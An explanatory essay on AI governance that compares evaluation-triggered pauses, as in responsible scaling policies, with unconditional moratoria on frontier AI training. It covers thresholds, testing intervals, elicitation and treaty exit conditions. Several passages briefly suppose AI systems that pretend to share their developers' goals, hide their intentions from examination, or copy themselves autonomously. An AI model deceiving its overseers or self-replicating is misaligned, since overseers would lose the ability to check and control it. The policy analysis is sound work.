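# Evaluation-Triggered Pauses and Unconditional Moratoria on Frontier AI Training

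## What are the two kinds of pause, and where did they come from?

Proposals to pause frontier AI call for a stop to training models stronger than any that already exist. They come in two kinds. A conditional pause begins only when a stated condition holds, usually a test result showing that a model has a dangerous ability its developer cannot yet guard against. An unconditional moratorium begins at once, or on a set date, whatever the tests show. An open letter set out the moratorium in March 2023, and a company policy set out the conditional pause that September. Supporters of the two have argued ever since.

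### Basic terms

A frontier training run trains a model that is expected to match or exceed the most capable ones in existence. One example is OpenAI's training of GPT-4, which the company released in March 2023. A hospital that trains a small network to find tumours in scans is not doing a frontier training run, and neither camp wants to stop it.

The usual measure of a training run's size is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to make the model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Campaigners have proposed a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP. A chip that performs a thousand trillion operations a second would take more than 300 years to do that many, and ten thousand such chips at full speed would take about twelve days. A run of that size therefore requires a large building full of scarce hardware, which is much of the reason people who want to limit training propose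 limiting compute.

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model could do something seriously harmful if it tried, or if someone directed it to. Testers might check whether a model can guide an untrained person through the laboratory steps for growing a pathogen. The test doesn't show what the model would choose to do. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, drew this distinction in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). Hubinger thought that careful engineering could make tests of ability reliable, but that nobody yet knew how to build a reliable test of whether a model would try to cause harm.

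A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a policy requires stronger safeguards or a pause. Anthropic (2026) sets one at the point where AI doubles the pace of AI progress, so that two years of advances at the 2018–2024 rate happen in one year.

### The open letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to humanity as a whole, published its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), on 22 March, eight days after GPT-4's release. The signatories called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all key actors. If the labs could not arrange that quickly, they said, governments should impose a moratorium.

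The letter called for labs and outside experts to spend the six months writing shared, independently audited safety protocols that would make new systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt. Work on making existing models more accurate and easier to interpret would continue. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on 31 March, the institute added that it was not seeking a ban on AI research in general or on products already on the market. Neither text gave a numerical threshold for "more powerful than GPT-4".

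OpenAI had written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced efforts to limit the growth of their compute. The signatories quoted this and replied that the point had come, but they named no test result as the trigger. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, noted that the calls for a temporary moratorium were not linked to dangerous capability evaluations.

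The signatories included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Stability AI co-founder Emad Mostaque. The Decoder's *Musk, Wozniak, Bengio* (2023) also listed Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers. Hundreds of people had signed by 29 March, and the count later reached 31,810.

AI companies did not pause but kept accelerating, with vast spending on infrastructure, although governments began to treat AI with more urgency, according to Wikipedia's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. In May the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about the risks, and staff of OpenAI and Google signed a statement acknowledging a risk of extinction. Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit that November. It is hard to say how much of this the letter caused, since GPT-4 itself had alarmed people.

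### The demand for an indefinite stop

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written about the dangers of AI for two decades, thought six months was far too short. Within days of the letter, Yudkowsky argued in a TIME article, discussed on the Effective Altruism Forum under the title *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), that the moratorium on large training runs had to be indefinite and worldwide, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Yudkowsky reasoned that it had taken more than sixty years to get from the first idea of artificial intelligence to the systems of 2023, and that making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long, or about sixty times the length of the letter's pause. Yudkowsky also believed that a first failure with superhuman AI would kill everyone, leaving nobody to learn from it.

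Under the plan, governments would shut down the large computer clusters, track every AI chip sold and cap the compute anyone could use to train a model. They would lower the cap over the years, because better algorithms let developers do more with less compute. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should be willing to destroy the cluster by airstrike, even at the risk of war. Forum readers disagreed about the airstrikes. One objected that bombing a country that never signed is not treaty enforcement. Another replied that a state that flouted the Biological Weapons Convention could expect much the same.

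A campaign followed separately from Yudkowsky's article. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, Joep Meindertsma founded the group in Utrecht in May 2023, after putting his job on hold, and it held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Its demand has since changed slightly. PauseAI (2024) called for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, the same threshold as in the open letter. By February 2025, PauseAI (2025) had dropped that threshold and called for a "temporary pause" on training the most powerful general AI systems, until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control.

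The 2025 text sets numerical thresholds, which the open letter lacked. It covers general-purpose models with more than 10¹² parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and models likely to score above 86% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Developers could train such a model only if they could guarantee its safety, so the ban would be permanent if that proved impossible. An international agency would also have to approve smaller training runs, from around a billion parameters upwards. The proposal's April 2026 wording models this agency on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with inspections of data centres and chip factories (PauseAI, 2026). A large enough coalition of countries could veto the deployment of a superhuman system even if it were safe.

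PauseAI holds that individual countries should pause now, but it wants a treaty because it does not expect them to pause for long while others keep developing AI. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* (2026), two of its leaders, Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes, write that its public demand is still a halt to the development of advanced general-purpose AI, eventually secured by a binding treaty. They call the pause a way to prevent catastrophe and say they would back a better one if it appeared.

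PauseAI's proposed agency would also evaluate models before deployment, though the group warns against relying fully on such evaluations. When there is no evidence either way, a conditional pause lets training continue until someone finds a danger, while PauseAI's treaty would keep training above the line illegal until someone shows that it is safe.

### Responsible scaling policies

Anthropic's first responsible scaling policy (RSP) took effect on 19 September 2023, three days before the open letter's six-month pause would have ended. The idea for such policies had come from ARC Evals, a team that tested AI models for dangerous abilities and soon became an independent non-profit called METR.

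METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (26 September 2023) defines an RSP as a policy that specifies the level of AI capabilities a developer "is prepared to handle safely" with its current protective measures, and the conditions under which it would be too dangerous to keep deploying or scaling until those measures improve. The developer names the observations that would indicate further scaling is unsafe and the protections it relies on. It also sets out tests that should catch the warning signs early, and commits to pausing if a model reaches the specified limits before the protections have improved enough. Outsiders should be able to check whether the developer keeps these commitments.

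METR's example of a model that could help someone make a bioweapon shows how this would work. The developer would need security good enough to stop thieves from copying the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Without that security, it would have to lock down the weights as best it could and stop developing models with such abilities. It would also need controls that reliably kept users from getting the dangerous help. Without those controls, it could not deploy the model, even to its own staff. For much more extreme abilities, such as the potential to cause human extinction, METR thought a policy might commit the developer to pause indefinitely, so a conditional pause need not be short.

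METR meant RSPs to appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it too early to worry. If the evaluations are accurate enough, development halts only where dangerous capabilities appear. That accuracy is far from assured, and METR conceded that the science of such evaluations was very new. It also expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend them to replace regulation. A month later it edited the page because readers worried that it seemed to present conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate pause, even if the world could reliably achieve one.

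METR also included an escape clause that would let a developer set its commitment aside if less careful rivals pressed ahead. The developer would first have to exhaust other ways of preventing the danger, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would then have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe.

Anthropic credited ARC Evals with inspiring its policy, which sorted models into AI Safety Levels loosely based on laboratory biosafety levels. It placed its 2023 models at level 2, for systems that showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were of no practical use to an attacker. Level 3 was for models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed low-level autonomy. The company left level 4 undefined and promised to write that level's safeguards before reaching level 3. If a model reached a level before the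 safeguards for it were ready, Anthropic would have to pause training more powerful ones. In *Responsible Capability Scaling* (2023), it described this commitment as perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy, though it withdrew the promise to pause unilaterally when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Other companies published similar documents under various names.

### The first long argument

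The two camps first argued at length that same September, when the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, held a debate on AI pauses. Scott Alexander's overview, *Pause For Thought* (2023), describes a range of plans that were all called pauses. In one, a leading lab would use its lead over its rivals to do safety work, which in theory it could do without anyone else's agreement. Alexander pointed to an anonymous researcher at a major lab who had discussed this strategy under the heading of conditional pauses. David Manheim wanted a monitoring agency, like the US drug regulator, that would clear small AIs quickly and watch frontier models closely. Much of the disagreement was about timing. A later pause would give safety researchers stronger models to study, while an earlier start would allow for the years it takes to negotiate treaties.

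Hubinger took up the argument in October, reasoning that anyone who wants a pause rather than a permanent stop must have some condition in mind for ending it, and could ask for that condition in an RSP. He added that labs and governments give up possible future gains more readily than present ones. The second point seems right, though limited. The first does not address the main disagreement, which is about how a pause begins. PauseAI has a condition for resuming training, but it objects to letting training continue until that condition is met.

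Conditional pauses were popular among experts, at least in principle. *Coordinated Pausing* cites a survey in which 93% of 51 respondents agreed that labs should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But the sample is small, and respondents could have agreed with the statement while disagreeing completely about what is "sufficiently dangerous."

### Three tests for a pause

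A pause is credible if it would happen when its terms require it. A company's promise to pause may be less credible because the company also runs the tests and interprets the results. A government could likewise announce a moratorium and then grant exemptions.

A pause is feasible if someone could adopt it and then enforce it, including against rivals and foreign states. Anthropic needed only its own board's approval to adopt its 2023 policy, while the pause PauseAI proposes needs a treaty that binds both the United States and China.

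A pause is robust if it protects people from dangers that nobody has detected. A moratorium has an advantage because it does not depend on detecting a danger, but it protects only against the systems it forbids.

As of December 2026, neither camp has what it asked for in 2023. Developers still publish capability thresholds, but Anthropic's policy, as revised in May, permits the company to pause where the original required it to. The moratorium camp has no treaty, but it has more than 134,000 signatures on a 2025 Future of Life Institute statement, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it is safe. *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (CNA, 2026) reports that by September 2026 some AI leaders were themselves calling for a slowdown.

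## When would each kind of pause start and end?

Anyone designing a pause has to settle five things. The trigger is the event that starts the pause. The scope is the work that has to stop, which could be every large training run or just one use of one model. The length may be a fixed number of months or open-ended. The exit condition is what must be true before the work can resume. The designer must also settle who decides when the trigger has occurred and when the exit condition has been met.

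The trigger separates a conditional pause from an unconditional moratorium, but the other parts can matter just as much. For example, a company could pause promptly when a test required it, then resume a week later because its exit condition was weak.

### Rohin Shah's list of options

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, listed the choices during the forum debate of September 2023, starting with the fastest. Under "full steam ahead", developers would build human-level AI as quickly as possible and test for safety only where testing didn't slow them down. Shah thought this would drastically increase the risk of an existential catastrophe. Under iterative deployment, the usual approach to new technology, developers would release a system, watch for harm, fix what went wrong and keep the ability to withdraw it.

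Shah preferred a conditional pause, and defined it as a regulation rather than a company's promise. Developers would have to stop improving capabilities once fairly standardised tests showed that a system had reached a set threshold of riskiness, with some room for error. They could continue only after giving enough evidence that the risk would not arise. Shah's example was a test of whether an AI system could copy itself and keep running without human help. The developer might have to pause when the system could do 80% of the necessary subtasks with 80% reliability.

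An unconditional temporary pause would ban models above a compute threshold that regulators would keep lowering. Shah supposed that the minimum resources needed to destroy the world shrink by half an order of magnitude a year. At that rate, a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to fall to 10²³ within four years. Governments might eventually replace the pause with some other system of control. Otherwise, the limit would fall so low that somebody would break the law and build an AI that could destroy the world. Shah ranked this option clearly below the conditional pause and was unsure whether it was better than iterative deployment.

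The slowest option was a permanent ban on progress towards human-level AI, covering training, training algorithms, chip design and the study of existing models. Shah tentatively thought this could be the best outcome on the list, perhaps with an exception for one closely monitored government project. A world able to coordinate that well could probably handle its other problems too. But Shah set the ban aside as unrealistic. Shah and the moratorium campaigners therefore disagree more about what to ask for while a well-enforced global halt seems unachievable than about whether such a halt would be good.

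### How the main proposals compare

Some later proposals are more specific than anything on Shah's list. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) presents a treaty drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superhuman AI. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Smaller runs would need neither. An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the treaty and could change the thresholds.

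Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants something much milder. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote, "Pacing does not mean halting model training." In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called a stop or pause infeasible and undesirable, but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The essay outlines a law that would, among other things, limit how fast AI can improve itself. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) describes this limit as a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a new model to help build the next one.

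The main proposals fill in the five parts as follows:

| Proposal | Trigger | Scope | Length | Exit condition | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 open letter | None; starts at once | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | Implied: shared, audited safety protocols | Labs, or governments if labs fail to act |
| PauseAI's treaty | None | General-purpose models above set limits on size, compute or test scores | Open-ended, possibly permanent | Developer can guarantee safety | An international agency |
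| Scher and colleagues' treaty | None | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, plus some AI research | Open-ended, possibly decades | Solutions to the critical alignment problems | Council led by the US and China |
| Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement | None | Developing superintelligence | Open-ended | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Not stated |
| Anthropic's 2023 policy | Model reaches a capability level before its safeguards are ready | Training more powerful models | Open-ended | Safeguards in place | The company |
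| Shah's conditional pause | Tests show a set level of risk | Improving capabilities | Open-ended | Evidence that the risk will not arise | Regulators |
| Amodei's proposed speed limit | Developer finishes a new frontier model | Using that model to develop the next | 60 to 90 days | None; the time runs out | Lawmakers set the wait |

Under Amodei's speed limit, the developer can go ahead after a set time even if nobody has learned anything. The wait would be more useful if the government could block training or releases, which Amodei also suggested, according to AIAIAI.FYI, because officials could then act on what evaluators found.

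Anthropic's voluntary pause is shorter still. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a frontier model for research on improving later ones. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this almost absurd. He compares it to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85 when the only safe thing is to stop. Amodei described the 14 days as an experiment and a small first step, and it does not seem to be more than that.

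### Is a responsible scaling policy just a better pause?

Evan Hubinger's 2023 case for RSPs depends on the exit condition. In *RSPs are pauses done right*, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who wants a pause, rather than a permanent stop, has some condition in mind for resuming.
2. A developer or government can write that condition into an RSP.
3. An RSP is easier to win than an immediate pause, because it is a concrete policy tied to visible risks and its strictest terms apply only to future models.
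4. So people who want a pause should campaign for an RSP that contains their condition.

The first premise is nearly true by definition, and it holds for the campaigners in the table. Hubinger dealt separately with people who want a permanent stop.

The second premise is less simple, because a responsible scaling policy (RSP) needs both a test result that stops scaling and a safety result that lets it resume. A campaigner's exit condition specifies only the safety result. Training continues for now unless the policy also sets the capability threshold at or below the level of today's models.

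According to Shah, supporters of a typical moratorium treat anything more powerful than GPT-4 as plausibly very dangerous. On that view, an unconditional moratorium is much like a conditional pause whose supporters think the condition already holds. Hubinger seems right that both camps could use the same kind of document, but that argument doesn't establish where they should set the threshold.

The camps also differ on who has the burden of proof, but only until a conditional pause begins. Before then, training may continue unless tests show that it is dangerous. Afterwards, as under a moratorium, training may resume only once it is shown to be safe. A conditional pause may therefore never begin if tests miss a danger, and either kind of pause may never end if nobody can devise a convincing test of safety.

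Hubinger accepted that last possibility. In 2023 nobody knew how to test whether a model capable of taking over was safe, so he wanted RSPs to leave an explicit gap for that test. Researchers would fill the gap once they understood the inner workings of models well enough to rule out a model that was only pretending to share its developers' goals. Until then, companies that reached models capable of taking over would have to stop scaling and could put the resources into that research instead. If companies kept to this plan, the halt could last decades.

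A supporter of the open letter replied to the case for responsible scaling that nobody should assume a pause will be temporary. Developers might at some point not know how to make the next generation safe, and it might not even be possible. A company that pauses until it believes things are safe also faces the same competitive pressure to resume that made it scale in the first place. The supporter wanted developers to prove safety to an outside body before continuing. Hubinger's plan already allows for an indefinite halt, so the objection about permanence has little force against it. The objection to letting companies decide when to resume is much stronger, at least against voluntary policies.

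Hubinger wanted governments to make RSPs mandatory. But in early 2025 a reader of *RSPs are pauses done right* argued that the title was true only of RSPs that governments enforce, perhaps internationally. The reader thought voluntary RSPs were unlikely to make a company pause on its own until it reached a reasonable level of safety. Hubinger answered that regulation was already the second step of the plan. The reader's point still seems fair for the policies companies had adopted by then, which all left the decision to the company.

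In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), in a commentary of the same title, quotes their principle that developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond "successive capability thresholds". Under this rule, a developer would train freely between thresholds and stop at each one until it had shown that its safeguards were sufficient. Downes thought this amounted to no limits at all. That conclusion is hasty, but the limits are supposed to evolve, and a company that could move them itself would have little reason ever to stop.

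### Three hard cases

A compute cap is triggered by the planned size of a training run, though it looks like the clearest example of an unconditional moratorium. Officials can know the planned size before training starts, whereas a capability test needs a model to test. Shah thought it important to evaluate a model's safety after training it, not before, and a cap prevents that for any training run above the limit.

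A pause that starts early has to rely on a crude trigger. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training leads to dangerous abilities, so they chose a low limit. Two models that anyone can already download, DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴, are above it. Under the treaty, people could keep using these models, but nobody could train another one at that scale. The cap is still unconditional in that a reassuring test result would not exempt a developer from it.

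Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, discusses the alternative of banning dangerous abilities directly, such as an AI system's ability to replicate itself. Such a ban might need no exit condition, since it would never cover safe systems, and it would look much like the companies' own policies. But nobody has defined levels of ability in a way that developers couldn't game, so Finke prefers a cruder limit that others can check, with conditions for relaxing it.

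The second hard case is an RSP whose safety conditions nobody can meet. Hubinger thought this was the best way to get a full stop, if people wanted one. It would work like a ban, except that developers could keep training until their models reached the capability threshold.

The length of the delay before a conditional pause depends on how far AI is from the threshold. David Manheim, who had proposed a pause starting in two years, told Shah in 2023 that AI was probably less than two years from the remaining warning signs, so Shah's conditional pause might start sooner. An obvious weakness of a voluntary RSP is that a company can rewrite its conditions if it finds them impossible to meet.

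The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, is harder to classify. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as a call for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause proposed in 2023. But the statement sets two conditions for ending the prohibition, scientific consensus and public buy-in. The prohibition is "not lifted before" both are met, and governments could keep it for other reasons even after that.

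Public buy-in, as a condition for ending a pause, is hard to reconcile with Hubinger's second premise. A company could promise to wait for public support, but no test of a model measures it, and a company with a product to sell would be a poor judge of it. A government could hold a vote, so at least one exit condition that many people want belongs in a law or treaty rather than a developer's policy.

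The statement's scope causes a different problem, because the signatories ask for a ban on developing superintelligence but set no limit on compute or test scores. A developer could train a model well beyond the current frontier and claim that it fell short of superintelligence. To stop that run, someone would have to judge beforehand what it might produce, which reintroduces a trigger of some kind. Scher and colleagues offer their treaty as one way to implement such a ban, with a FLOP limit in place of that judgement.

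### How earlier moratoria ended

Matthew Barnett, another participant in the 2023 debate, divided past moratoria on technology into those that soon ended and those that became lasting bans. The first group included the voluntary halt to recombinant DNA research in 1974, the 2014 moratorium on gain-of-function research (experiments that can make viruses more dangerous) and a partial moratorium on genetic screening in 2013. The second included the 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests, which a treaty made law in 1963, and bans around the world on human cloning and on editing genes that people pass to their children.

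These cases are weak evidence of how long an AI pause would last. The DNA researchers restarted once they had agreed on safety rules, and the open letter proposed that AI labs do the same within six months. Human cloning has few commercial backers, so there has been little pressure to lift the bans. Frontier AI has enormous commercial backing and, so far, no agreed safety rules comparable to those for DNA research.

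Barnett put the chance of an indefinite pause at between 10% and 50%. He defined an indefinite pause as legal restrictions that would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years and have no fixed, predictable end. Governments could write such a ban into law. They could also keep extending a temporary one, as Germany did after the Fukushima accident in 2011, when a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy became part of a complete phase-out. Or they could make the rules so strict that hardly anyone could comply. Barnett's example was nuclear power in the United States, where new plants are legal but capacity has barely grown since 1990. A government-enforced RSP with impossible conditions would work in much the same way.

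Barnett expected governments to extend a temporary AI pause by default. An AI system might hide its intentions even under close examination, so proving one safe could take decades or longer. Unused hardware and ideas would also build up during the pause. This overhang would give governments another reason not to lift the pause, since capabilities could jump suddenly once training resumed. The difficulty of proving safety could prolong any pause with a strict exit condition, including a conditional pause. A looser condition would avoid this delay but make it easier for companies to resume too soon, as the open letter's supporter feared.

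Barnett worried more about what it would take to sustain a pause. Based on an estimate of the human brain's computing power, he thought developers might eventually train human-level AI with about 10²⁴ FLOP, which cost around $1 million in 2023. The price of computation had halved every two to three years since 1945. Even if a worldwide ban on chip technology raised hardware costs about tenfold, further progress could cancel the increase in a decade. Better algorithms would lower the cost further, and stopping research on them would mean policing what people normally regard as free speech. Barnett concluded that holding a pause for more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state. He would accept such a state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but he did not think the evidence came close to showing that.

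Shah agreed about the evidence, and agreed that a pause would eventually need a police state if research and hardware kept improving. But governments could ban those improvements too, and Shah thought this would be much easier than building a police state. Shah also didn't accept that a long pause would leave civilisation stuck, because people could still make progress through other technologies such as human augmentation.

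This answer works well for hardware, since few companies can make advanced chips, but less well for algorithms, which a small team can improve on ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues do propose restricting research, as narrowly as they can, drawing on experience with nuclear and chemical weapons. The objection came up again in November 2026, when the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks called for a pause on a conference panel and the entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that a training ban would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*).

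### Writing the end into a treaty

Campaigners for a treaty have given much more thought to its restrictions than to how those restrictions would end. Finke tries to fill this gap in a paper for a July 2026 workshop. He assumes that NATO's members and China have agreed to limit the compute used in training. Meeting a "relaxation condition" would raise the limit one step, and meeting a "termination condition" would end the agreement.

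Past treaties offer little guidance on when to end a pause. Finke examined treaties on nuclear arms, warships, biological weapons, climate and the ozone layer, and found none with specific criteria for declaring its purpose achieved and ending it. Their exit clauses mostly deal with countries that want to leave early. The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, though the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate.

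According to Finke, a good condition for relaxing the limits would track the actual level of risk, even if companies try to meet it only on paper or opponents of AI try to keep the limits in place forever. Finke gives this criterion the most weight. Countries should also be able to tell when the condition has been met, keep enough freedom to leave, and have some precedent to reassure them.

A fixed time limit is easy to verify and has plenty of precedent, but it provides almost no information about risk, and developers could spend the time preparing to race when it expired. An absence of AI accidents is also fairly easy to check. But someone could cause accidents on purpose to prolong the treaty, and a period without accidents from restricted models would be weak evidence about the safety of stronger ones. The only condition Finke rates highly for accuracy is progress in preparedness, which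 means better safety research and a society better able to withstand AI's effects.

Measuring that progress would itself require tests. One possible condition is that paid testers fail to make a capable system produce harmful output. Finke describes a system that no tester defeated on all ten test cases in a 3,000-hour trial, but several people did so within five days after the developers opened it to the public. A moratorium probably can't end well without a reliable test, even though it can begin without one.

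Finke therefore recommends putting off the choice. The limits would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing them. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society, and the member countries would have to agree to them. If they couldn't, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end.

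A country could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances by giving four months' notice. Finke chose that period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and members would need time to respond if a country outside the treaty started building one.

The plan makes it easier for wary governments to sign, because none would be committing permanently. But it reverses the burden of proof when the five years end. An extension needs agreement, so a country that wanted the limits to end could refuse, and they would lapse even if nobody had shown that larger models were safe.

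## How does a test result lead to a pause under a company's policy?

Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic was the first company to publish a responsible scaling policy and that 11 others had adopted similar policies by early 2026. The 2023 and 2024 versions of Anthropic's policy, written before the company decided to drop its promise to pause, show each step between a test and a pause.

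### Choosing the threats and thresholds

In 2023 Anthropic limited its policy to catastrophes that an AI model directly caused, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company worried that people might misuse a model to build a biological weapon or attack computer networks, and that a model might act on its own, spreading copies of itself and behaving in ways its developers never intended.

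Anthropic's policy set a level 3 threshold for each threat. For misuse, a model reached it by substantially raising the risk of catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks. For autonomy, a model reached it by succeeding at half of a set of tasks that tested for early signs of self-replication. Anthropic later demoted the autonomy trigger to a checkpoint. Abilities counted even if they appeared only after fine-tuning or with tools or better prompts, provided these additions cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

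The self-replication threshold was a number, so anyone with the results could check whether a model had reached it. The misuse threshold depended on what "substantially" meant, and Anthropic admitted that experts still disagreed about the threats. But it clearly excluded other companies' models from the comparison, because a rival's dangerous model would not make Anthropic's own acceptable.

### Testing at intervals

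Anthropic promised to test for the next level's abilities after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even if that fell in the middle of a training run. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods. If 10²⁴ operations with a new technique produce as capable a model as 4 × 10²⁴ did with the old one, effective compute has risen fourfold with no increase in operations. Anthropic planned to estimate effective compute from how well its models performed, for example at predicting text they had not seen.

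The company also promised to test every three months, because fine-tuning and new tools can make a model more capable without a new training run. Testers could begin with a quick test, such as a multiple-choice exam, and move on to slower ones only if the model did well.

A low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get a high one, a process called elicitation. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may look harmless, but someone who stole the model could remove the refusals with a little fine-tuning, so testers had to get past them. A partly trained model may also do badly because nobody has fine-tuned it yet, so Anthropic committed to doing some fine-tuning partway through training. It conceded that nobody could determine the true upper limit of what a model can do.

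Anthropic reported that in the first year it finished one round of tests three days late and ran some tests without basic techniques such as asking the model to reason step by step. It thought neither lapse had done much harm. The delay hardly matters, but leaving out the techniques is more worrying because it makes a low score less informative.

### How much time did the safety margin buy?

Anthropic tried to set its tests to trigger while a model would still need six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level. This margin was wider than the fourfold increase between tests so that training could safely continue while staff ran them.

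How long that gives them depends on how fast effective compute grows. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses an example to explain what it means by progress doubling in speed. If a developer trains with three times as much compute in one year and its algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows ninefold. If progress doubles in speed, the developer fits two such years into one, and effective compute grows 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

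If effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, a *k*-fold rise takes 12 × ln *k* / ln *g* months. In the worst case under the fourfold rule, a model falls just short of triggering a test, crosses the warning level immediately afterwards, and nobody tests it again until effective compute has risen fourfold.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Fourfold rise, when the next test is due | Sixfold rise, when the model becomes dangerous | Time left to test and halt |
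|---|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | 7.6 months | 9.8 months | 2.2 months |
| 81-fold | 3.8 months | 4.9 months | 1.1 months |

About two months is probably enough for a serious round of tests. One month is tight, particularly if AI progress has just doubled in speed and staff have other concerns.

In both cases, the three-month rule would have let testers catch the model earlier, because after three months effective compute would have risen only about 1.7-fold at the slower rate and threefold at the faster one. The fourfold rule triggers a test before the three-month rule only when effective compute grows more than 256-fold a year.

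Growth may also be faster than the illustration suggests. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) estimated that between 2018 and 2024 compute grew 4.2-fold a year, better algorithms contributed a further factor of 2.8, and improvements after training contributed another factor of 3. Multiplied together, these give growth of about 35-fold a year, which would use up a sixfold margin in six months.

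This arithmetic assumes that ability rises smoothly with effective compute and that the tests trigger while a model is still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from danger. The second assumption came into doubt in the first year, when Anthropic found that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish that margin. It could not predict the margin with confidence using its methods, so it relied on observation and rough estimates.

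### What happened when a test triggered?

As in METR's bioweapon example, the 2023 policy had separate safeguards for training and for release. The training safeguards, which Anthropic called containment measures, were mostly security against theft. The release safeguards, called deployment measures, included filters that catch dangerous requests.

If a test triggered and the next level's containment measures were ready, Anthropic could switch them on and carry on training. Otherwise it had to pause and work out how dangerous the model was. What it did next depended on the answer:

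- If the test had been too cautious and the model was not close to the next level, Anthropic would write new tests, amend the policy with its board's approval and resume.
- If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the company had defined that level and put its containment measures in place.
- If the model had already passed the level, Anthropic would lock down the weights at once. The chief executive and the head of security, among others, would then decide whether to delete them.

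Anthropic's policy had a separate rule for a model already on sale that turned out to be more capable than its tests had suggested. The company would stop offering the model to new customers and check whether existing uses amounted to an emergency.

The first of these outcomes was an obvious weak point, because a company with an expensive training run on hold would be deciding whether its own test had been too strict. Some such option was still necessary, since tests designed to trigger early are bound to produce false alarms. The requirement for board approval was a check on abuse, but not an independent one.

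Anthropic also promised to arrange its finances so that it could afford a pause. Customers would have kept the models they already had, so a pause would have delayed new products without cutting off existing income.

Anthropic could release a model only if outside experts, after spending at least many dozens of hours on each subject, could not get catastrophic help from it. The company could still train a model that did not pass this test, provided security was good enough and it had defined level 4. The policy therefore addressed theft and misuse more than the dangers of what training itself might produce.

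### From preset tests to an argued case

In October 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance. It had found that preset tests could miss new dangers or trigger too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. It also dropped the sixfold margin because the science was not good enough to predict confidently how large it should be.

Under the new policy, a full assessment was due after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of improvements made after training. Anthropic said the old three-month interval had pushed teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality. The longer interval matters most if progress speeds up. At 81-fold yearly growth, effective compute rises ninefold in six months, so a timely assessment would depend on the fourfold rule.

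The assessment had four parts. Staff had to:

1. work out who might cause a catastrophe with the model and how, and argue that they had not left out any serious threat;
2. run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, and check that a low score was not the fault of the test;
3. try to bring out the model's full ability with the resources a realistic attacker would have, using versions without safety training;
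4. forecast, informally, whether further training or better elicitation would change the results before the next round.

One threshold was whether a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic compared what such a person could achieve using the model with what they could achieve using the online resources of 2023, given funding and up to a year. Another threshold was whether a model could do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic or dramatically speed up AI progress.

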